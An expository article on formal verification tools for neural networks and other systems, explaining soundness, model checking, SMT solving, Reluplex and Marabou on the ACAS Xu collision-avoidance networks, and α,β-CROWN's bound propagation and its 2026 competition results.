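# Formal verification tools for image classifiers, control systems and planning systems

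## What a formal verification tool proves, and about what

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise requirement. A formal verification tool is a program that looks for such a proof, or for a case in which the system breaks the requirement. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the practice to 1949, when Alan Turing proved by hand that a small program always stops and always returns the factorial of its input. Designers of integrated circuits now routinely use verification tools, according to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), and programmers use them to find bugs and security holes. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to image classifiers, car and aircraft controllers, and programs that draw up plans.

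Every verification task has four parts: a mathematical model of the system, a specification, a procedure that compares the two, and the verdict it returns. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, in a form that a tool can check. Seshia and colleagues divide the model into the system and its environment, because nobody can judge a braking program without some description of the brakes and the road.

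The tool returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means the specification holds in every case the model allows. A counterexample is a concrete input, run or plan that violates the specification, and an engineer can usually replay it to find the fault. "Unknown" means the tool stopped without proving the specification or finding a counterexample. Some tools also output a certificate, which contains evidence for the verdict and can be checked by a simpler program.

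### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a matrix of weights A, a list of biases b and an activation function f. The layer maps an input x to f(Ax + b). The designer chooses the activation function before training sets the weights and biases. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

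Bollig gives a network with two inputs that computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is simply the larger of the two inputs. Then Bollig keeps the structure and changes the numbers:

0.24·max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

It is much less clear what this one computes. Bollig lists three values: 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These suggest that it also returns roughly the larger input, which can be written as a specification: for all inputs between 0 and 100, the output differs from the larger input by at most 0.25. All three values satisfy this specification, but it is false. The pair (100, 0) is a counterexample because it gives 107.9, which is almost 8 too high.

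The original network's output stays at or below 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, because the output is always one of the inputs. A procedure that uses little computation might track only the range of each term. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 1. The middle term also lies between 0 and 1, and the last is 0. Adding these ranges gives an output between 0 and 2. This range is an **over-approximation**, a simpler set that contains every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. Here it includes impossible outputs because the procedure treats the two occurrences of x₂ as independent.

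A tool is **sound** if every "proved" it returns is true of the model it analysed. The range-tracking procedure is sound because every real output lies inside the range it computes. If the specification were "the output never exceeds 2", it would correctly return "proved". A tool is **complete** if, given enough time, it settles every question of its class. Range-tracking is not complete, because it returns "unknown" for the limit of 1 even though the property holds. Splitting the problem into two cases proves this property. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is x₁; otherwise, it is x₂. Neither can exceed 1. A tool that checks every on/off combination of the ReLUs in this way is complete for such networks, but each extra ReLU can double the number of combinations.

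The terms vary a little between papers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues, says an incomplete solver may return "violated" when its over-approximation includes outputs outside the permitted set, even if the network never produces them. *FAME* (2026) calls this result "don't know", which seems the better description because finding a violation requires a concrete input that causes it.

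**Falsification** is a search for counterexamples that proves nothing when it finds none. For example, the specification that the same network's output never exceeds 0.99 is false, but ten random pairs of inputs between 0 and 1 will all miss the violation about four times in five. A search that adjusts the inputs to increase the output would find it almost at once, but even that kind of search can fail on a harder problem. Seshia and colleagues still count best-effort search as formal verification when it works from a formal specification, and they point to its use on automotive systems.

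### Verification, validation and testing

All of this assumes that somebody has chosen the right specification and an adequate model. **Validation** checks that choice, whereas **verification** checks the system against the specification. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which verification answers the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" If the user of Bollig's network needed the smaller of the two inputs, the network would be useless to them even though the proof that its output never exceeds 1 would still be correct.

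Errors of this kind are common. According to *Sciduction* (2012), industrial specifications are rarely complete and sometimes contradict themselves, and a wrong model of the environment can hide real bugs. Engineers also cannot always take the specification from written standards. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues wrote in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that nobody could yet turn the standards for autonomous systems into formal specifications that tools could check.

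Unlike both, testing runs the system, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases. Liu and colleagues point out that a neural network has effectively infinitely many possible inputs, so no set of tests can cover them all. But a test can run the real machine in the real world, which a proof never does. A crude model can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test.

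### Three systems and a specification for each

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each label; the label with the highest score wins. One would like to specify that it recognises cats correctly. Albarghouthi considers that hopeless, since people train networks for such tasks precisely because nobody can define the tasks mathematically. What one can specify is that small changes to the pixels must not change the label. In Liu and colleagues' notation, x₀ is a given picture, ε the largest permitted change and i\* the correct label, and the specification is

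if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then yᵢ\* > yⱼ for every other label j.

A classifier is locally robust at an image x₀ if it gives the same label to every image within ε of x₀. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, this covers every image made by raising or lowering any or all of the pixels in x₀ by up to 0.01 each. Local robustness does not require the classifier to base its label on relevant features of the image, or to label images outside this range correctly.

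A controller is a program that repeatedly reads measurements and sends commands to a physical system. For a car that must stop at a point m, the specification might be that its position x satisfies x ≤ m at all times. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so a controller that starts braking only at m is too late. The model must therefore include both the program and differential equations that describe how position changes with speed and speed with braking. Engineers call this combination of discrete decisions and continuous motion a hybrid system. They use the term closed loop when they analyse the controller and the physical system together, each acting on the other.

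A planning model describes the available actions, including the preconditions that must hold before each one and the effects that hold after it. A planning problem adds an initial state and a goal, and a plan is a sequence of actions intended to lead from the initial state to the goal. For example, a robot is outside a locked storeroom and its goal is to be inside. It can take a key, unlock the door if it holds the key, and enter if the door is unlocked. The specification is that every action in the plan must be executable when its turn comes and that the final state must satisfy the goal. The plan "take the key, unlock, enter" meets this specification, but "unlock, take the key, enter" fails at the first step because the robot does not yet hold the key.

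### How the tools search

**Model checking** is the automatic, exhaustive exploration of a model's states. Merz, in *An introduction to model checking*, explains it with a lift. Each state includes where the lift is, whether it is moving, and which floors have waiting calls. The model checker starts with the initial states, tests whether the property holds in each, and adds to the search every unvisited state one step away. If the number of states is finite, the search must end. If a state fails the test, the path to it is the counterexample. Merz used the model checker SPIN to check that the lift never leaves the legal range of floors and never passes a floor with a waiting call. A building with four floors gave 6,151 states, and one with six gave 194,556. This growth, known as state explosion, forces modellers to simplify, so an error the tool finds may come from the simplification rather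 than the system.

**Temporal logic** is a notation for properties of whole runs. Its main operators are G, "always", and F, "eventually". Merz's requirement that the lift answers every call to the first floor has the form

G(call at floor 1 ⇒ F lift at floor 1).

The operators can be combined, and their order matters. GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p means that from some moment on p holds permanently. A lift that keeps returning to the first floor but never stays there satisfies the former and violates the latter. Swapping two letters can thus change what a tool proves, which is one reason validation matters even for a one-line specification. Safety properties ("nothing bad ever happens") also differ in practice from liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). A finite run can refute a safety property but not a liveness property, because a lift that has not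 come by the end of the run might still come later.

"Eventually" sets no deadline. A **timed automaton** can set one because it adds clocks to a diagram of states and transitions, and the transitions can read and reset those clocks. In a minimal example from lecture slides by FCUP, the science faculty of the University of Porto, a clock starts at 0 and an action may occur when it shows 5. If the action occurs, the clock resets and the cycle repeats; otherwise, the system stays idle forever. A clock can show any real number, so even this model has infinitely many states, and enumerating them would never finish. The tools instead group the clock readings into finitely many zones and search those. One such tool is Uppaal, a toolbox for real-time systems. *A Tutorial on Uppaal* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2005) reports its use on communication protocols and multimedia applications.

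An **SMT solver** (satisfiability modulo theories) takes a set of constraints and tries either to find values that satisfy them all or to show that none exist. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) starts with a school puzzle. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, with Alice aged 18 and Bob 14. To prove a claim, the user asserts its opposite. For Bollig's maximum network, one would enter the formula for the output, the limits of 0 and 1 on the inputs, and the constraint that the output is greater than 1. The reply "unsat" then proves that no input within those limits gives an output above 1. If such an input existed, the solver would return "sat" with its values.

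A **theorem prover** is a program in which people build proofs, usually with some automatic help, while a small trusted core checks each step. Luckcuck notes that such proofs can cover systems with infinitely many states, though the tools are harder to learn than model checkers and the results are harder to explain to people outside the field. The prover itself could have a bug, and Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, discusses two established ways to guard against this. One is to store the whole low-level proof so that a small independent program can check it again. The other, the LCF architecture, lets only a small kernel create theorems, so a mistake elsewhere in the program cannot produce a false one.

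### Rules and weights

Luckcuck distinguishes symbolic components, which work from explicit statements and rules, from sub-symbolic ones such as neural networks, which extract what they need from large amounts of data. Symbolic components are usually easier to inspect and verify because they rest on logic and people can read their statements directly. For example, anyone who knows the building can read the robot's planning model and say whether unlocking the storeroom really takes a key, but nobody can check the number 0.84 in Bollig's altered network this way. However, somebody has to write the rules, and some tasks cannot be reduced to rules. Luckcuck advises using symbolic components for high-level decisions and planning, keeping learned ones for jobs such as vision, and arranging the system so that a learned component's mistakes cannot spread.

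That advice moves some of the difficulty to the sensors. As Luckcuck acknowledges, a proof about a symbolic decision-maker assumes that its sensor data is correct, and a neural network may well produce that data. But properties of a network can be proved even if the network is hard to interpret. Its weights define an exact function, built in the ReLU case from only multiplication, addition and max(0, z), and a solver can analyze that function without anyone knowing what the weights mean.

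## Exact solving for small networks: Reluplex and Marabou

Before 2017, verification tools could handle only very small neural networks, typically with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. One workaround was to check only a region around an input, small enough that no ReLU in the network switches on or off within it. The network is linear in that region, so a standard solver can handle it, but the proof doesn't apply outside the region. Researchers at Oxford and Stanford then built two tools that could verify larger regions, one for image classifiers and one for a collision-avoidance system.

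### Searching an image classifier layer by layer

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a tool developed at Oxford. The user supplies a picture, a region around it in which a person would give every picture the same label, and a set of manipulations, which are small changes that represent things like a scratch or a different camera angle. DLV applies the manipulations one after another until it leaves the region, and checks the label after each one. Because the steps have a fixed size, the number of pictures to check is finite.

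The number of pictures to search can still be enormous. A handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and if each pixel may rise one grey level, fall one or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10³⁷⁴. DLV therefore carries the region and the manipulations forward into the hidden layers and searches there. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), it uses the SMT solver Z3 to ensure that robustness at a deeper layer implies robustness at a shallower one. Huang and colleagues ran DLV on classifiers with up to 1,000 labels. For one trained on small colour photographs, it found slightly altered images of cars that the network labelled as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse.

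When DLV finds no such picture, its proof assumes that the label does not change and change back within a step, because DLV checks only the end points. This assumption is reasonable for pixels, which take whole-number values from 0 to 255, but hidden layers contain real numbers, so someone has to choose small enough steps. Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford (2017) objected in *Reluplex* that a "proved" result from DLV holds only if the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region. Their own tool, also called Reluplex, leaves no gaps between points, but it works only for ReLU networks and they tried it on much smaller ones.

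### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex is an SMT solver with built-in support for ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, b for the value before the function and f for the value after it. The weights and biases become linear equations between these variables, and each ReLU adds the constraint f = max(0, b). As with any SMT solver, the user enters the negation of the desired property, along with the range of inputs. A result of "unsat" proves that the property holds for every input in that range.

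Without the ReLU constraints, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could solve this problem. Simplex starts by giving every variable a value, possibly outside its bounds, and then corrects the out-of-bounds values one at a time. Correcting one variable may push another out of bounds, which simplex then corrects. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable has room to move in the direction that would help, the constraints have no solution. Katz and colleagues extended simplex by letting the search temporarily violate ReLU constraints as well. Reluplex repairs a violated ReLU constraint by changing either b or f so that the constraint holds.

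Their running example has one input x, two ReLUs and an output y:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The network's output is the absolute value |x|. Katz and colleagues describe it as identical to the input, which is true for the inputs they consider, from 0 to 1. To test the claim that no input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1, Reluplex looks for a counterexample, subject to the equations b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. All variables start at 0.

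| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

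The verdict is "sat", and the input 0.5 is the counterexample. Reluplex never had to consider separately whether each ReLU was on or off.

It can sometimes avoid this for true properties too, by tightening the bounds on its variables as it goes. For example, if inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the property is that the output stays below 1.5, a counterexample would need f₁ + f₂ to be at least 1.5. Neither ReLU can output more than 1, so each must output at least 0.5, which means both are on. But the first ReLU outputs at least 0.5 only if x ≥ 0.5, and the second only if x ≤ −0.5. No input satisfies both, so the property holds.

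If repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. The ReLU is on (b ≥ 0) in one and off (b ≤ 0) in the other, and in both its constraint becomes linear. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that splitting after five repairs of the same ReLU worked well. One split can also settle other ReLUs. In the example, assuming that the first ReLU is on makes x at least 0, which switches the second off. Since there are finitely many ReLUs to split, the search always ends, and the method is sound and complete.

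### Why the worst case is exponential

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here a proposed solution is an input to the network, and the computer checks it by running the network once. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and nobody has found one.

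The proof shows that networks can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-complete. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and replace "not C" by 1 − C. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

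This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false. A network that adds up the results for m clauses can output m only if some choice of true or false for the letters satisfies every clause, so deciding whether the output can reach m solves the puzzle. The construction must also stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues give for this also allows 0.5, but the result still holds, because requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0 for each input x allows only 0 and 1.

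In practice, solving time depends on how many ReLUs remain undecided, meaning that the known bounds allow them to be either on or off. For n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Some networks are easier than this, even though the problem is NP-complete. On the networks Katz and colleagues studied, Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the tightened bounds decided the rest.

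Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries that each had a solution, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The networks in these tests came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table, but the table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They replaced it with 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has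 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier versions had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not cover every input. Katz and colleagues therefore checked ten properties, some on one network and others on many:

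| Property, in short | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours for the finished checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
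| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
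| 9. Intruder nearby, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

The results total 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The size of the input region can affect solving time as much as the size of the network. The network for property 7 has the same number of ReLUs as the rest, but the property covers every heading and every distance up to 60,760 feet, whereas property 3 covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles.

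Checking property 8 exposed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. The tool confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already shown, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. The 35 violations of property 2 came from a mistake in the specification, which is a matter of validation. The networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the team later judged this acceptable.

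They also tested local robustness at five inputs to one network. At one input, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 per input value that altered the advisory, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could. At another, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.1 altered the advisory. This proof took four hours, compared with six seconds for changes of up to 0.01.

These proofs do not show that two aircraft stay apart, because each property concerns one advisory from one network at one moment. For example, Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is coming straight at the aircraft, but a network that always advised a turn in the wrong direction would satisfy it. A proof of separation would also need a model of how the aircraft move after each advisory and how the system switches between its 45 networks. Another group had already used a hybrid-systems proof to find regions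 where a lookup-table version of the related ACAS X system avoids collisions, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two methods in future work. The results for single networks are also slightly uncertain, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed and could not completely exclude rounding errors.

ACAS Xu was also an unusually convenient case because its designers could state what they wanted in feet, radians and feet per second, and had a table to compare the networks with. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance for assessors of autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan consider Reluplex promising for well-specified traditional systems that are reimplemented with machine learning. They do not think it carries over to cameras and other perception systems, which lack such a specification.

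### Marabou

The first version of Marabou was a from-scratch implementation of the Reluplex procedure and supported only ReLU and maximum functions. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that supports more than ten types of non-linear constraint and uses a different default search.

The new search, DeepSoI, considers all the broken constraints together, whereas Reluplex repairs them one by one and may break one while repairing another. DeepSoI keeps the linear constraints satisfied and adds up how far the current values are from satisfying the ReLU constraints. A solver tries to reduce this total to 0, at which point the values describe a real run of the network. In the |x| example, the values x = 0, f₁ = 0.5 and y = 0.5 satisfy the linear equations if b₁, b₂ and f₂ are all 0. The total is 0.5 because f₁ should be 0. Moving x to 0.5 and updating b₁ and b₂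 to match reduces the total to 0. When Marabou has to split, it splits on the constraint with the largest estimated effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the old procedure in their experiments.

Marabou also pushes the current bounds through the network layer by layer each time it reaches a new case, to decide more ReLUs in advance. It can divide a problem among several processors. To do this, it splits the input ranges if there are at most ten inputs, and usually splits ReLUs if there are more. It can also run several copies of the same search with different random choices. Storing each split as a change of bounds, without adding equations, more than halved the running time of the simplex component. Version 2.0 can output a proof certificate with some of its "unsat" answers.

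Researchers have since used Marabou on other kinds of systems. One is Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a shared computing cluster. The specification was that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved this for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations in others. Another team used Marabou to detect infinite loops in a robot's navigation by searching for a state to which the robot would always return within a fixed number of steps.

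The ACAS Xu networks are still used to test new tools. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call them the oldest benchmark in the field in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. They appeared again in the 2026 edition of an annual competition between verification tools, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, which gives 186 instances. Each tool has 116 seconds per instance, which keeps the whole set within six hours. In 2017, Reluplex took more than two and a half hours on average for each of its 41 proofs of property 1.

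The competition also included two new sets of problems derived from ACAS Xu. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition, with the best score of any tool that ran without a graphics processor, but it is not among the 13 tools ranked in 2026. By then the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, were small for the competition, whose largest image classifier had 138 million.

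## Proving image classifiers robust: α,β-CROWN

An image classifier with 138 million parameters is far too large for a solver that repairs ReLU constraints one at a time. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, starts with a quick, loose bound on the network's output and spends more computation only where that bound is too loose to show whether the classifier is robust. CROWN is an earlier method for computing such bounds, and the tool tightens them by adjusting two sets of numbers, α and β. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced β. A team at the University of Illinois now develops the tool.

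### A box around a picture

The specification is local robustness, which requires every picture x within ε of a given picture x₀ to get the correct label of x₀. The distance is ‖x − x₀‖∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, so these pictures fill a box centred on x₀. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so papers usually write ε as a fraction of 255. With ε = 2/255, each value may change by up to 2 in either direction. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so its box contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures.

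Wang and colleagues check this one rival label at a time, treating the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds the rival's as an extra output layer. If the smallest margin in the box is above 0 for every rival label, the classifier is robust at x₀. Cordeiro and colleagues use a related definition, in which the scores may change by at most a constant δ anywhere in the box. This definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so a network that misclassifies every input in the box can satisfy it.

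Testing tools for classifiers can find errors but cannot prove that none exist. DeepXplore, which Pei, Cao and colleagues released in 2017, takes several networks built for the same task and alters a picture until their outputs differ. It also tries to activate units that earlier tests left inactive. It found thousands of errors. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack on classifiers, repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that shrinks the margin and moves any pixel that leaves the box back into it. Several verifiers run an attack like this first, because a counterexample ends the task at once, and look for a proof only if the attack fails.

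### From intervals to sloping lines

A network with one input and three ReLUs is enough to show how the proof works:

h(x) = max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), for x between −2 and 2.

The specification is that h(x) stays below 1.5, or equivalently that the margin 1.5 − h(x) stays above 0. It is true because h(x) never exceeds 1: it is 0 up to x = −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0, falls linearly back to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. A verifier can't inspect the whole graph of a large network, so it has to work with bounds.

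Interval bounds take the least compute. The first term lies between 0 and 3, the middle one between −4 and 0, and the last between 0 and 1, so h is at most 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. This bound is sound but too loose to prove a bound of 1.5, because intervals treat the terms as independent, while the first term reaches 3 only at x = 2, where the middle term is −4.

CROWN keeps the connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines, which still depend on x. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, so that the ReLU is undecided. Then

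max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l) and max(0, z) ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph. To bound h from above, CROWN uses the upper line for the two terms with a plus sign and the lower line for the term with a minus sign. The input x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, which gives the line ¾(x + 2), and x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, which gives ¼(x + 2). Adding everything up,

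h(x) ≤ ¾(x + 2) − 2αx + ¼(x + 2) = 2 + (1 − 2α)x.

For x between −2 and 2, the right-hand side is at most 2 + 2·|1 − 2α|. If α is 0 or 1, the bound is 4, no better than intervals, but if α is ½, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 2. α,β-CROWN finds good slopes with the same kind of gradient steps used to train networks. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, so stopping the search early can loosen the bound but can't make it false.

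In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the last layer of ReLUs with lines, which leaves a linear expression in the previous layer's values, and repeats this until only the pixels remain. The result has the form a·x + c, where a contains one coefficient per pixel value. Its smallest value in the box is a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), which a computer can evaluate immediately.

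No choice of slopes gets h below 2. At x = 0 the lines allow the first ReLU to output 1.5 and the third to output 0.5, although the true values are 1 and 0. To prove the specification, the tool has to use more information about the network.

### Splitting, and what β adds

**Branch and bound** splits a problem that the bounds can't settle into smaller ones and bounds each in turn. Splitting the middle ReLU of h gives one case with x at least 0 and one with x below 0. In the first case, x lies between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU is certainly on and outputs x + 1, while the middle one outputs x. The third is still undecided, but its input now lies between −1 and 1, which gives the tighter line x/2. Together,

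h(x) ≤ (x + 1) − 2x + x/2 = 1 − x/2,

which is at most 1. In the other case the middle and last ReLUs are off, and the first has the line (x + 2)/2, which is also at most 1. Both bounds are below 1.5, so the specification holds, and 1 is the true maximum.

The choice of ReLU affects how much a split helps. If the tool split the first ReLU instead, at x = −1, the bounds would be 0 on the left and 4/3 on the right. These bounds would be enough here, but they are looser, and a harder problem might require another split. Wang and colleagues describe one method that estimates the gain from splitting each ReLU and another that tries the most promising few before choosing.

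A split in h shortens the range of x. But a ReLU in an image classifier may depend on thousands of pixel values, and requiring their weighted sum to be at least 0 usually doesn't narrow the range of any one pixel. Older verifiers passed such conditions to a linear-programming solver, which can use them but is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor (GPU). Plain CROWN is fast but ignores the conditions.

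The multiplier β lets CROWN use them. Suppose the tool splits h at x = 0 but keeps the old ranges. In the case where x is at least 0, the middle ReLU outputs x, so the bound becomes 2 − x. Over the old range its largest value is 4, at x = −2, which isn't even in this case. The tool therefore adds βx, with β at least 0:

h(x) ≤ 2 − x + βx.

This bound is still correct, because βx is never negative when x is at least 0. With β = 1, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 2. The remaining gap between 2 and 1 comes from the outdated ranges of the other two ReLUs, which α,β-CROWN tightens in the same way.

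The multiplier also reveals cases that contain no inputs. In h, the third ReLU can't be on (x at least 1) while the middle one is off (x below 0). For that combination the tool adds β(x − 1) and β(−x), which sum to −β. Raising β pushes the bound down without limit, so the tool can discard the case. According to Wang and colleagues, bound propagation without split constraints misses many such cases and so can't guarantee a complete search unless it runs extra checks that take a lot of computation.

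Cutting planes can also bring the bound below 2. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every real input but excludes some of the impossible outputs the lines allow. In h, the first ReLU's output exceeds the middle one's by at most 1, and the third's never exceeds the middle one's. Since h is the sum of these two differences, it is at most 1 + 0 = 1, without a split. Useful inequalities are harder to find in a large network. BICCOS, one of α,β-CROWN's methods, infers them from cases that branch and bound has already closed.

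A newer addition, called Clip-and-Verify, cuts away parts of the input region (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Applied to h, it could work as follows. With α = 0 the bound is x + 2, which is below 1.5 for every x below −0.5. With α = 1 it is 2 − x, which is below 1.5 for every x above 0.5. Only the inputs from −0.5 to 0.5 need more work. On that range the first ReLU is always on and the third is always off, so α = ½ gives a bound of 1. The developers report that the method cut the size and running time of one set of control problems by more than half.

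All of this suits a GPU, which can bound many cases in parallel. Wang and colleagues found the method up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming on a common benchmark of small colour photographs. Like Reluplex, the search is complete given enough time.

### The 2026 competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, each a set of networks, specifications and time limits, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with or without a GPU as the team prefers. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 scoring, in which a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it would be right more than 15 times out of 16. Tools get no bonus for finishing before the time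 limit.

The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Without this step, one set of 1,080 questions about a small sentence classifier would make up almost a third of the result. The regular track consists of the 24 benchmarks that at least half the teams voted for, so a perfect score is 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved, of 3,373 |
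|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Its developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track, some of them with collaborators, which might look like an advantage. It doesn't seem to explain the win, because on those seven α,β-CROWN scored about 644 points and Vibecheck about 646.

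SuperSimple is a minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and returns "unknown" if none of these settles the question. It never splits a ReLU, yet it solved 46% of the regular track. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help most with properties that are true but hard to prove. SuperSimple also solved 149 of the 150 questions in a benchmark on malware classifiers, and Kaulen suggests that benchmarks this easy are no longer a good measure of progress.

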